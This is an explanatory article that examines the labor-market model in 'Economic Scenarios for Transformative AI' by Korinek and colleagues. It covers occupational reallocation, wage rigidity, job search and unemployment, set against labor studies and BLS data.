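The model has a single kind of capital, with one rental price and one supply schedule. An AI chip, a delivery truck and an office building all earn the same return, and demand for chips raises the rent on all of them. In reality, manufacturers might expand the supply of chips quickly. Other capital would then hardly become more expensive, and wages would do better than in the baseline. Or shortages of electricity and chip factories could make computing power scarce for years. Its owners would collect much of the gain, while the owners of ordinary offices, perhaps emptier than before, might lose. Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI acknowledges that it does not distinguish computing power from other capital, and a single supply elasticity can't represent either case well.

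They also leave out improvements in the tasks that machines already did before 2024. If trucks or factory robots became more productive, their work would get cheaper, and with an elasticity below 1, spending would shift toward tasks that people do. Korinek and colleagues say this could be important for sustaining the labor share, so their results may overstate its fall.

The model also omits an effect that works in the opposite direction. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so investors have to offer them a higher return. In a common textbook version, each additional point of growth in consumption per person raises the required return by one point. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth ends up 13 points above normal, while the return to capital rises by less than 2. The comparison is too simple, since growth that fast would not last and foreign savers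 would not share in all of it. But "Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" says that the omitted effect could raise the return substantially, and that there are plans to include it in a later version. Wages could then be much lower. In the extreme scenario, a return of 10.3 percent instead of 8.3 takes the average wage from 9.7 percent above the no-AI path to 9.2 percent below it, so each extra point of return lowers the average wage by roughly 9 percent.

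## How many jobs move between occupations, and what each group is paid

In the extreme scenario, pay is 11.5 percent below the no-AI path in cognitive occupations and 33.6 percent above it in all others. In the substantial scenario, pay is 0.3 percent below that path in cognitive occupations and 5.9 percent above it in the others. The gap opens because AI shifts demand for workers between occupations faster than workers can move.

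### Where people would work if moving were easy

Korinek and colleagues begin with an economy in which people change occupations instantly and everyone earns the same wage. They call each group's employment in that economy its target. To find it, they look at the occupations AI doesn't touch. An electrician takes as long to wire a house as she did before, so demand for electricians depends only on how large the economy is and how much electricians cost:

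gap in ln(target employment) = gap in ln(output per worker) − σ × gap in ln(wage)

Demand for wiring grows in proportion to the economy. A higher wage reduces that demand, but by only half the percentage increase in the wage, because σ is 0.5. In the substantial scenario, the paper's exact equations give output per worker 0.085 log points above the no-AI path and a common wage 0.017 log points above it. The target for all other occupations is therefore 0.085 − 0.5 × 0.017 = 0.076 log points higher, or 7.9 percent.

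AI doesn't change the size of the labor force in the model, so these workers have to come from cognitive occupations. The other occupations employ 0.60 times as many people as the cognitive ones, so a 7.9 percent gain in the other occupations is a 4.8 percent loss in the cognitive ones. "Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" doesn't report its targets for 2030, so the first two rows below are calculated from its formula. All the figures are relative to the size of the labor force.

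| Change in employment by the start of 2030, percent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, all other occupations, since 2024 | +1.3 | +7.9 | +38.9 |
| Target, cognitive occupations, since 2024 | −0.8 | −4.8 | −23.4 |
| Actual, cognitive occupations, since mid-2026 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |

The target of −4.8 percent and the paper's −3.9 percent differ for two reasons. The target counts from 2024 and includes a fall of about 0.5 percent by mid-2026. The rest of the difference arises because cognitive workers end up earning less than the common wage assumed in the target, so employers keep a few more of them.

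A chart in Anthropic's tool, with figures that match the substantial scenario, shows 2.5 percent of all workers displaced from cognitive work by 2030. This includes 1.8 percent who have moved into other occupations and 0.7 percent who still need to move. In a US labor force of roughly 170 million, a little over 4 million people would be displaced, about 3 million of whom would have jobs in other occupations. These are net movements, and far more people change occupations in both directions in ordinary times.

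The ratio of 0.60 is approximate because the authors calculate it from numbers of workers, while the model's equations define it as a ratio of spending on the two groups' work. The two ratios would be equal only if both groups earned the same on average, and cognitive workers earn more. If cognitive workers received 70 percent of all pay, for instance, the ratio would be 0.43 and the cognitive target would fall by 3.4 percent instead of 4.8, with labor measured by what it earns.

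### Why assistance also releases workers

Most of the movement comes from tasks that AI takes over, but AI that only helps people also reduces the number of workers an occupation needs. Suppose a law firm's staff spend 100 hours on 100 contract reviews. With the substantial scenario's gain of 0.45 log points, the same reviews take 64 hours. Reviews are now cheaper, so clients order about 125. Those take 80 hours, leaving 20 hours for other work.

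To a first approximation, the rise in the other occupations' target is the sum of these two sources:

(1 − ρ)ψmd + (1 − σ)(1 − ψ)mda

The first term is the net loss of tasks for people, which is 0.0675 in the substantial scenario. The second is the labor freed when AI assists people, which is only 0.007 because AI assists with 3 percent of the economy's task instances. In the modest scenario, AI assists people as often as it replaces them, and assistance accounts for almost a quarter of the movement between occupations.

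The second term depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ were 1, clients would order enough extra reviews to keep the staff as busy as before. If σ were above 1, assistance would draw workers into the occupation instead of releasing them.

### Why pay splits

Workers take time to change occupations, so for several years employers in the other occupations have fewer workers than they want. In the substantial scenario, employment in these occupations at the start of 2030 is about 5 percent above its 2024 level, compared with a target of 7.9 percent (both calculated from the paper's equations). The economy is 8 percent larger than it would be without AI, so at unchanged pay, buyers would want about 3 percent more of this work than there are people to do it. A 1 percent rise in pay reduces demand by only half a percent, so pay has to rise about 6 percent to eliminate the shortage.

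The shortage is much larger in the extreme scenario. GDP is 0.28 log points above the no-AI path, and employment in the other occupations has grown by only 0.13 log points, or 14 percent, compared with a target of 39 percent. Twice the difference between 0.28 and 0.13 is 0.30 log points, which accounts for pay that is a third higher. In Anthropic's example, if AI speeds up design work and permits, more building projects can go ahead, and they all need construction workers.

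In cognitive occupations, AI removes some work and economic growth brings part of it back. By the paper's formulas, AI in the substantial scenario removes about 12 percent of the labor these occupations need, and the larger economy adds back about 8 percent. Employment falls by roughly the difference, and pay barely changes. In the extreme scenario, AI removes 45 percent. Even with an economy that is a third larger, employers would want about 27 percent fewer cognitive workers if pay stayed at its level in the no-AI path. Because pay falls, employers keep a small share of the workers they would otherwise cut.

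The 33.6 percent raise is an average over very different jobs. The model applies the same raise to cooks, home health aides and electricians, and it assumes that a worker who moves from an office job immediately earns the new group's full wage. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this second assumption ignores the loss of seniority and of skills specific to the old occupation. Displaced workers would probably crowd into jobs that need little training, which would hold down pay there, while licensed trades could see raises well above the average.

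### How quickly cognitive pay adjusts

If cognitive pay fell far enough, employers would have work for everyone attached to cognitive work, and nobody would lose a job because of AI. In the model, pay moves toward that market-clearing level only gradually. The wage rigidity ξ is the share of the gap between actual and market-clearing pay that remains after a year. Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI sets ξ at 0.5, so pay closes a little under 6 percent of the gap each month.

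Suppose the common wage stays at 100 and the market-clearing wage for cognitive workers drops to 80. Their pay would be about 89 after one year, 85 after two and 82 after three. With a rigidity of 0.9, it would still be 98 after the first year. In the scenarios, the market-clearing wage keeps falling as AI spreads, so actual pay stays above it. Employers then want fewer workers than they have, so they lay some off.

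The difference between cognitive pay and the common wage adjusts slowly, but when the common wage rises, cognitive pay rises with it immediately. In the extreme scenario, the common wage is about 7 percent above the no-AI path by the paper's formulas, so completely rigid cognitive pay would also be about 7 percent above that path.

Economists disagree about how rigid pay is, and Korinek and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Employers reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it. If real pay could fall only through inflation, closing a large gap would take a decade, which suggests a rigidity near 0.9. But the pay of new hires moves almost one for one with productivity, and displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 because they expect rigidity to weaken when a shock is large, visible and permanent. They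 note that employers often cut pay in 2009 and 2020, and that real wages fell by several percent when inflation rose in 2021–23.

Some of this evidence fits ξ poorly. The inflation of 2021–23 reduced real pay across the economy, whereas ξ describes how fast one group's pay falls relative to everyone else's. Displaced workers' losses are concentrated among those who change occupation, but in the model these people receive the other group's higher wage.

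In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' pay ends up about 12 percent below the no-AI path, but this could happen without employers cutting anyone's salary. If prices rise 2 percent a year, wages on the no-AI path rise nearly 14 percent in dollars between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, so a salary frozen for that whole period would end up 12 percent below the path. Employers would have to start the freeze before most of the displacement had happened.

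Recent data on pay are conflicting. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. It found that employers had adjusted to AI by changing how many people they employed, mainly by hiring fewer young workers, and had not changed base pay, which is consistent with rigid pay.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found the opposite. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and reported a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 where AI use was high, with no detectable effect on employment. But the decline was 24.3 percent for service workers and absent among top earners. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises in the tight labor market after the pandemic, and the end of those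 raises could explain part of the result. The payroll evidence is more direct because it follows the same firms month by month, although it doesn't isolate the effect of AI either.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

Korinek and colleagues rerun the two larger scenarios with other degrees of rigidity. The wage and GDP figures are differences from the no-AI path, and the cognitive employment figures are changes since mid-2026. All figures except the degree of rigidity are percentages.

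| Scenario and wage rigidity | GDP | Cognitive wage | Wage in all other occupations | Cognitive employment | Cognitive unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, 0.5 (baseline) | +8.3 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.9 | 4.5 |
| Substantial, 0.75 | +7.9 | +0.7 | +4.5 | −4.6 | 5.1 |
| Substantial, 0.9 | +7.7 | +1.4 | +3.7 | −5.0 | 5.4 |
| Extreme, 0 (fully flexible) | +36.6 | −42.2 | +70.1 | −1.3 | 2.6 |
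| Extreme, 0.5 (baseline) | +32.4 | −11.5 | +33.6 | −21.5 | 17.9 |
| Extreme, 0.75 | +30.5 | −2.9 | +25.8 | −25.9 | 21.7 |
| Extreme, 0.9 | +29.2 | +2.8 | +21.1 | −28.5 | 24.0 |

Pay rigidity makes little difference in the substantial scenario, except that it leaves cognitive workers' pay slightly above the no-AI path instead of slightly below it. In the extreme scenario, it determines whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or lose jobs. With fully flexible pay, almost all of them keep cognitive jobs and their unemployment rate is slightly lower than normal, but they earn 42 percent less than they would without AI. With very rigid pay, almost a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, and those who keep their jobs earn 2.8 percent more than they would without AI.

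Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI describes a trade-off between lower pay and lost jobs. For cognitive occupations as a whole, total pay falls more when wages are flexible. Total pay (pay multiplied by employment) falls by about 43 percent when wages are fully flexible, 31 percent in the baseline and 27 percent when wages are very rigid. This is because demand for cognitive labor responds weakly to its price, so a 10 percent pay cut saves fewer than 10 percent of jobs. Rigid pay therefore protects the group's total income, but more people lose their jobs and GDP is lower.

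The case of fully flexible pay also shows a weakness of the model. The two groups start with the same wage, but by 2030 workers in other occupations earn almost three times as much as cognitive workers. Many people would leave office work for that much more pay, but in the model a wider pay gap doesn't make workers more likely to quit or look elsewhere, and they change groups only after becoming unemployed. The fall of 42 percent is therefore best read as an upper limit. It would also require employers to cut salaries by about a third in dollars, assuming 2 percent inflation.

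### Whether exposed occupations shrink at all

Cognitive employment falls in all three scenarios, though some economists who read a draft questioned whether it would. One of the open criticisms Anthropic lists is that occupations exposed to AI might grow.

The model can't represent that view. Automation removes work from cognitive occupations, new tasks replace at most all of it, and assistance releases labor as long as the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, so no combination of the five AI inputs can raise the cognitive target. With the substantial scenario's other inputs, the paper's formula gives growing cognitive employment only if σ exceeds about 3.6. If AI assisted workers and never replaced them, any value above 1 would be enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often AI replaces people and how much more cognitive work the economy would buy if that work became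 cheaper.

Both outcomes have happened before. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations that lost many routine tasks to computers after 1980.

| US workers, 1980 to 2018 | Employment | Average real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

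They argue that the effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks disappear. Computers took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as recording transactions. The remaining work was solving problems that required training, so fewer people qualified and pay rose. Inventory clerks lost their most skilled tasks, such as computing prices, but still counted stock and filled shelves. More people could then do the job, so employment grew and pay fell.

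Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise a task requires by how rare and specialized the words in its official description are, and compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018. Pay rose and employment fell in occupations where the remaining work required more expertise, while pay fell and employment rose where it required less.

This challenges the model's account of pay more than its account of jobs. In the extreme scenario, cognitive pay and employment fall together, whereas when the expertise a job requires changes, one tends to rise as the other falls. If AI took over the hardest part of legal work, more people might do legal work at lower pay. But the study also found a separate effect from the number of tasks, with occupations that lost tasks shrinking, as the model assumes. Korinek and colleagues cite the study and say they have not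 yet built differences in expertise into their model.

The two models also differ on the elasticity of demand. Autor and Thompson set it above 1 for an occupation's output, while the scenarios use 0.5. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because the economy needed only so much bookkeeping. The two assumptions conflict less than they seem to, because buyers can replace one occupation's work with another's more easily than they can replace cognitive work in general. Some exposed occupations could grow, as inventory clerks did, while the cognitive group as a whole shrank.

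So far there has been no general decline in employment in the jobs most exposed to AI. In the ADP sample, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent for all jobs. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from Stanford's SIEPR, reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed. Job postings for software developers, who are highly exposed, grew faster than postings for other occupations in the year before the review.

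Employment in about 140 occupations that AI could most easily automate grew by 1.7 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, faster than before the pandemic, according to a study by the fund manager Vanguard reported by KTVZ. By contrast, an analysis described in Digital Watch's *AI is reshaping employment patterns across the US labour market* found that more exposed occupations have contracted since 2019, and that the gap between them and less exposed occupations has widened since late 2022. A decline that began in 2019 can't be due to generative AI alone. Job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, also before ChatGPT was available. Some researchers attribute this to rising interest rates, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*.

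The clearest decline in employment is among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. This supports the model's distinction between automation and assistance, but the model has no age groups, so it would spread the losses across workers of all ages.

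Steady employment in exposed occupations is so far consistent with all of the scenarios, because the paper's formulas put the cognitive target in mid-2026 only slightly below its 2024 level: 0.3 percent lower in the modest scenario, 0.5 percent in the substantial one and 0.8 percent in the extreme one.

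## Layoffs, job search and unemployment

In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment is down by more than a fifth by 2030, while employers in other occupations want almost two fifths more workers than they had in 2024. Unemployment rises because people take time to move from cognitive jobs to other occupations. Korinek and colleagues calculate this movement month by month.

### A month in the model

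Suppose a claims adjuster works for an insurer with 1,000 people in cognitive jobs, at the end of 2029 in the extreme scenario. At current pay, the insurer wants only 985 of them next month. It starts by not replacing people who leave. In normal times, 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month, or about six people here. Fewer leave when work is hard to find, because 55 percent of the normal quit rate rises and falls with the chance of getting a new job. By late 2029, only about three would leave. To get down to 985, the insurer lays off another 12, including the adjuster.

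The model's "quits" include ordinary dismissals and temporary jobs that end, as well as voluntary departures, because the authors set the quit rate to match how often employed people become unemployed for any reason.

This ordinary turnover is large compared with the job losses in the milder scenarios. By the paper's formulas, employers' demand for cognitive workers never falls by much more than 0.2 percent a month in the substantial scenario. At least 0.28 percent of these workers leave every month, even when job prospects are hopeless, so employers never need to lay anyone off because of AI. Unemployment still rises because employers don't refill all the jobs that people leave, and job seekers find fewer openings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in payroll data, where employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. In the extreme scenario, demand starts to fall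 faster than workers leave around the start of 2028, and layoffs begin.

In the same month, employers in the other occupations advertise jobs to replace the people who left and to fill part of their shortfall against the staffing target described earlier. They expect to fill about 64 percent of openings within the month, so they post roughly 156 openings for every 100 people they want to hire.

A formula then turns searchers and openings into hires:

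H = χ × S × v / (S^ι + v^ι)^(1/ι)

H is the number of hires in a group of occupations, S the number of searchers, v the number of openings, χ = 0.76 and ι = 1.27. Economists call this a matching function, and this version comes from a 2000 paper by Wouter den Haan, Garey Ramey and Joel Watson. With 100 searchers, it gives 44 hires if there are 100 openings and 64 if there are 300. No more than 76 percent of searchers find a job in a month, however many openings there are.

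The adjuster struggles to find work mainly because employers in her own occupation have stopped hiring. In normal times, an unemployed cognitive worker has about an 18 percent chance each month of finding another cognitive job and a 4 percent chance of finding a job outside cognitive work (both calculated from the paper's figures). The model treats all cognitive employers as one, so in a month when they lay people off, they post no openings and the chance of finding another cognitive job falls to zero.

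Real employers would lay off some people while hiring others. This would hardly change total unemployment, because the number of cognitive jobs depends on how many workers employers want at the going wage. But more people would be unemployed at some point, each for less time.

### The search discount

Most of the adjuster's chance of finding a job is now in the other occupations, where she is at a disadvantage. The model represents this with a search discount, μ, which reduces the weight of anyone looking for work outside their old group. One hundred unemployed cognitive workers count as 17 searchers for jobs in other occupations in the modest scenario, 8 in the substantial scenario and 4 in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, each of the 100 therefore has 4 percent of the chance that an unemployed electrician or cook has of getting one of those jobs.

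The value of 0.17 comes from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Among unemployed people who found work between 2010 and 2019, 19 percent of those from cognitive occupations took a job in the other group, and 11 percent of those from the other group took a cognitive job. Many recorded changes of occupation are coding errors, which Korinek and colleagues removed with a method by Carlos Carrillo-Tudela and Ludo Visschers.

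These percentages can't serve as the discount directly, because they also depend on which group is hiring more. A cognitive job-finder's odds of crossing over are 19 to 81, or 0.23. In the model, these odds equal μ times the other group's hiring rate divided by the cognitive group's. The odds in the opposite direction are 11 to 89, or 0.12, and equal μ times the same ratio upside down. Multiplying the two odds cancels the hiring rates and leaves μ squared:

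μ = √(0.23 × 0.12) = 0.17

The paper gives two reasons for using lower values in the larger scenarios. Managers and professionals cross over only 10 percent of the time when they find work, compared with 28 percent for sales and office workers. A discount fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09. The authors also presume that crossing over gets harder when much of a group is searching at once for jobs that other employers haven't yet created.

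Neither reason is very strong. The first assumes that AI mainly displaces managers and professionals. If it mainly displaced sales and office workers, such as call center agents, the discount should be higher than 0.17, perhaps close to 0.3 by the same arithmetic. The second partly repeats what is already in the model. The matching function lowers everyone's chances when there are more searchers per opening, and the model represents jobs that don't exist yet by having openings posted gradually.

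The survey data also can't distinguish people who couldn't change occupation from people who didn't want to. An accountant who lost her job in 2015 could usually find another accounting job, so her not becoming an electrician is little evidence of what she would have done if accounting firms had stopped hiring. On the other hand, nobody has observed a displacement as large as the one in the extreme scenario, and the jobs that are easiest to enter would fill up first. The value of 0.04 is a guess. Korinek and colleagues more or less concede this when they write that neither this parameter nor the next can be estimated precisely.

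### How fast other employers advertise

Each month, employers in the other occupations advertise a fraction of the jobs they want to add. This fraction, the posting speed, represents their capacity to recruit and train people, and its values are pure assumptions. A construction company that wants 100 more workers advertises for 10 of them this month in the modest scenario, 25 in the substantial and 50 in the extreme, in addition to replacing those who leave.

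Faster posting of job openings should help displaced workers, partly offsetting the harder search in the extreme scenario. The effect is small because the matching function limits how much extra openings can help. The last row of the table multiplies the search discount by 0.76, the highest monthly chance of finding a job that any searcher can have.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
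| Search discount | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 100 unemployed cognitive workers count as | 17 searchers | 8 searchers | 4 searchers |
| Share of the shortfall advertised each month, percent | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Highest possible monthly chance of crossing over, percent | 12.9 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

At the start of 2030 in the extreme scenario, employers in other occupations have about four openings for each searcher, after applying the search discount. The paper's formulas then give the claims adjuster a 2.7 percent chance of finding a job each month, close to the ceiling. Her chance depends far more on the discount than on how fast employers post openings. With employment and unemployment kept at their 2030 levels, her chance would be about 2.0 percent if employers advertised only a tenth of their shortfall, as in the modest scenario, and about 10 percent if instead the search discount were 0.17.

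If 2.7 percent of laid-off cognitive workers who were still unemployed found work each month, only 28 percent would find it within a year, compared with about 95 percent in normal times. In 2025, 1.7 million of the 7.3 million unemployed people had been looking for work for 27 weeks or longer, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment*.

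### How unemployment reaches 17.9 percent

The next table divides the labor force into four parts. The shares are approximate because they are calculated from the unemployment rates and changes in employment that the paper reports.

| Percent of the labor force | Normal times | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed in cognitive occupations | 60.0 | 57.4 | 46.9 |
| Employed in all other occupations | 36.2 | 38.0 | 41.2 |
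| Unemployed, last job cognitive | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10.2 |
| Unemployed, last job in another occupation | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations lose jobs equal to 13.1 percent of the labor force. Other occupations add 5 percent, and the remaining 8.1 percent is extra unemployment. The last two rows add up to the overall unemployment rate of 11.9 percent. The unemployment rate for the cognitive group is its unemployed workers, 10.2 percent of the labor force, divided by everyone in the group, employed or not: 10.2 / (10.2 + 46.9) = 17.9 percent.

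The unemployment rate among people from other occupations falls from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent. About four out of five people hired in these occupations have worked in them before. Six times as many unemployed people come from cognitive occupations, but after the discount they count for less than a quarter as much in total as the unemployed from other occupations. Many of the hires only replace workers who left, since people in the other occupations quit about twice as often as usual when work is so easy to find.

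The 11.9 percent unemployment rate is higher than the annual peaks after the 2008 financial crisis and in 2020. Korinek and colleagues put the 2020 peak at about 8 percent. Monthly unemployment briefly rose above 11.9 percent in the spring of 2020, then fell quickly. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is still rising at the start of 2030 because cognitive occupations are losing jobs faster than displaced workers can move into other occupations. Korinek and colleagues describe the 17.9 percent rate for cognitive workers as far above any postwar rate in the United States.

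The scenarios' unemployment rates are also slightly too low to compare directly with official ones. The model puts normal unemployment at 3.8 percent, but the official rate for 2025 was 4.3 percent, or 7.3 million people in a labor force of 170.8 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. The model seems to leave out the 770,000 unemployed people who had never had a job and so belong to neither group of occupations. Without them, the official rate would also be 3.8 percent. Adding half a point to the scenarios' rates to match the official definition gives roughly 12.4 percent in the extreme scenario and 5.1 percent in the substantial one.

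### The flows in the tool

Anthropic's chart of worker flows shows only the substantial scenario, in which 72 percent of displaced workers have moved into other work by 2030. NPR reported that in the extreme scenario, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones.

The paper's results give about the same numbers. The 13.1 percent of the labor force shown as displaced in the table above is 13.7 percent of employed people, because the labor force also includes the unemployed. The 5 percent who have found work in other occupations are 5.2 percent of employed people, or 38 percent of those displaced.

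The figures NPR reported are net changes in the number of jobs, although its wording suggests a count of dismissed workers and how many of them later found work. Part of the fall comes from employers not replacing people who leave for ordinary reasons. The model also doesn't track individual workers, so it can't show whether the person who moved into new work was the claims adjuster or an accountant who lost her job two years later but found new work sooner. Economists who reviewed the draft said this gives only a coarse picture of what displaced workers lose, and Anthropic lists the criticism as unresolved.

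### What slow reallocation costs

If everyone displaced by AI immediately found work in the occupation with the highest demand, GDP in the extreme scenario would be about 43 percent above the no-AI path by 2030, as calculated earlier from the paper's exact equations. With slow job search and slowly adjusting pay, it is 32.4 percent above that path. Slow reallocation lowers annual GDP by about $3.6 trillion by 2030. In the substantial scenario, GDP would be 8.9 percent above the no-AI path with immediate reallocation and is 8.3 percent above it with slow reallocation, a loss of about $0.2 trillion.

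Only part of the $3.6 trillion loss in the extreme scenario comes from people being out of work. If pay is fully flexible, overall unemployment is 3.1 percent, lower than normal, yet GDP is only 36.6 percent above the no-AI path, because tens of millions of people remain in cognitive occupations even though other employers would pay them far more. Putting everybody back to work wouldn't recover the whole loss unless many people also changed occupation.

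### What happened to displaced workers in the past

Every two years, the US government surveys people who recently lost a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers 3.3 million people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025, after at least three years in it, because their employer closed, moved, ran short of work or abolished their position. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of them had new jobs, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labor force. Sales and office workers were about as likely as any group to have new jobs, at 69.2 percent. The rate for managers and professionals was 65.3 percent, the same as for production and transport workers.

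These results are better than in the extreme scenario, where 38 percent cross over, but they include people who returned to their previous kind of work, and they come from much smaller displacements. Over the three years, 7.4 million workers lost jobs in this way, including those who had held their jobs for less than three years. The substantial scenario displaces a little over 4 million by 2030, which supports the paper's claim that the labor market has absorbed changes of that size before. The extreme scenario displaces about 23 million, on top of ordinary job losses.

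The survey is more useful for judging what the model leaves out. In the model, nobody leaves the labor force because of AI, so a 62-year-old manager who loses her job keeps looking until she finds another. In practice, many people her age stop looking. In January 2026, 57.3 percent of displaced workers aged 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent of those 65 and over had new jobs, compared with 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54. Among displaced workers 65 and over, 64 percent had left the labor force in January 2014, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2014). The Bureau found that the share was 49 percent both in the previous survey and in January 2020, so it doesn't simply follow the job market.

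People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. If 15.7 percent of the workers displaced in the extreme scenario left the labor force, the overall unemployment rate would be about 10 percent instead of 11.9, by a rough calculation. Employment would be no higher, though, and some people who might later have moved into other work never would. The model probably overstates unemployment and understates how many people stop working for good. The share who leave could be larger than in past displacements, because the workers most at risk from AI are older, well educated and well paid, according to Fortune (2026).

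In the model, anyone who changes groups has to become unemployed first. In reality, many people line up a new job before leaving the old one. They would have good reason to in the extreme scenario, where the ratio of pay in other occupations to cognitive pay ends up about 50 percent higher than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues note that much of the historical movement between occupations happened through people entering and leaving the labor force. Including both kinds of move would bring unemployment below the model's figures. The model also leaves out the fall in consumer spending after mass layoffs, which would push unemployment up.

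In the model, re-employed workers immediately earn the full wage of their new occupation, which is too optimistic. In January 2026, only about 49 percent of displaced workers who had gone from one full-time job to another earned as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. Such losses fall mostly on people who change occupation, as nearly every displaced worker has to in the extreme scenario. The model therefore probably overstates average pay and GDP, since a former claims adjuster won't wire houses as fast as an experienced electrician. Lower starting wages could raise or lower unemployment, because employers might hire more beginners if they could pay them less, but some displaced workers would hold out for something better.

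The model adds new workers to each group of occupations, and to the unemployed, in proportion to its current size. A graduate in 2029 therefore has the same chance of being in a cognitive job as the rest of the labor force, even in months when cognitive employers are hiring nobody. If employers mainly stop hiring beginners, as the payroll data suggest, unemployment will rise most among people who have never had a job, and the model's unemployment rate doesn't count them. But cognitive employment can also shrink with fewer people changing occupation in mid-career, because beginners can choose to train as electricians, for example, and older office workers retire every year. Experienced workers may therefore fare better than the model implies, and graduates worse.

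## Why faster research adds little by 2030

In the extreme scenario, the economy spends a third more on research at the start of 2030 than it would without AI, yet its stock of ideas is only 0.61 percent larger. The difference is 0.20 percent in the substantial scenario and 0.07 percent in the modest one. Korinek and colleagues call it surprising that research adds so little. New ideas account for less than one percentage point of the extreme scenario's 32 percent rise in GDP.

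The stock of ideas stands for all the knowledge that makes people more productive, such as better methods, designs and scientific results. If it grows by 1 percent, every worker can do 1 percent more of every task. On the no-AI path it grows by 1.67 percent a year.

### How research turns into ideas

The model's equation for new ideas, with the paper's values filled in, is

growth rate of ideas = ν × R / A^2.86

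where R is the amount of research, A is the stock of ideas and ν is a constant. Twice as much research produces ideas twice as fast. But each 1 percent added to the stock lowers the growth rate by about 2.86 percent, because people find the easier ideas first.

The exponent comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who compared the growth of research effort with the productivity growth that followed. Their estimate implies that research effort has to grow 3.1 percent a year to keep TFP growing 1 percent a year. To convert this figure to their own units, Korinek and colleagues first multiply it by labor's 60 percent share of income, because they measure ideas by their effect on workers' productivity. This gives 1.86. They then add 1, for a total of 2.86, because they measure research by its cost, and a given budget pays for fewer researchers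 as wages rise.

On the no-AI path, research spending therefore has to grow 4.8 percent a year (2.86 × 1.67) to keep ideas growing at their usual rate. GDP grows only 2 percent a year, so in the model research rises from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030. In this kind of theory, which economists call semi-endogenous growth, research produces growth, but growth can stay high only if research keeps expanding.

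AI affects this process only by raising research spending. Research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so spending on it rises by the same percentage as GDP. In the paper's example, an economy that AI has made 5 percent larger does 5 percent more research, which raises TFP growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. In the last twelve months of the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent instead of 1.67 percent.

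### Why the effect takes decades

If research rises by 1 percent and stays there, the stock of ideas grows faster at first. But the larger stock makes further ideas harder to find, so growth slows back to its old rate. By then the stock is about 0.35 percent (1/2.86) larger than it would have been. In the extreme scenario, research is 0.28 log points above the no-AI path in 2030. If it stayed that far above, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 0.10 log points higher (0.28 × 0.35).

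Half of that gain would take about 13 years under the paper's formulas. The extra research also arrives late, because it follows GDP, and half of the GDP gap opens during 2029. More than half of the 0.61 percent accumulates in the last twelve months. The total equals the gain from doing a third more research for about 14 months.

The next table shows what the same formulas give if research had instead jumped to a higher level in mid-2026 and stayed there.

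| Permanent increase in research from mid-2026 | Ideas above the no-AI path, start of 2030 | Mid-2046 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 percent (the extreme scenario's 2030 level) | 1.7 percent | 6.6 percent | 10 percent |
| Twofold | 5.1 percent | 18 percent | 27 percent |
| Tenfold | 36 percent | 93 percent | 124 percent |

If AI had doubled research in mid-2026, new ideas would raise workers' productivity by about 5 percent by 2030. That is not negligible beside the 8 percent rise in GDP in the substantial scenario. The small effect in the paper therefore depends heavily on the assumption that research grows only as much as GDP.

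### Is research like the rest of the economy?

Korinek and colleagues explain the small effect partly by the physical tasks that hold research back, since a laboratory still needs people to run experiments and build equipment. In their equations, however, research uses a share of the economy's total output, so it includes cooking, wiring and truck driving in the same proportions as the rest of the economy, rather than the mix of tasks found in a laboratory.

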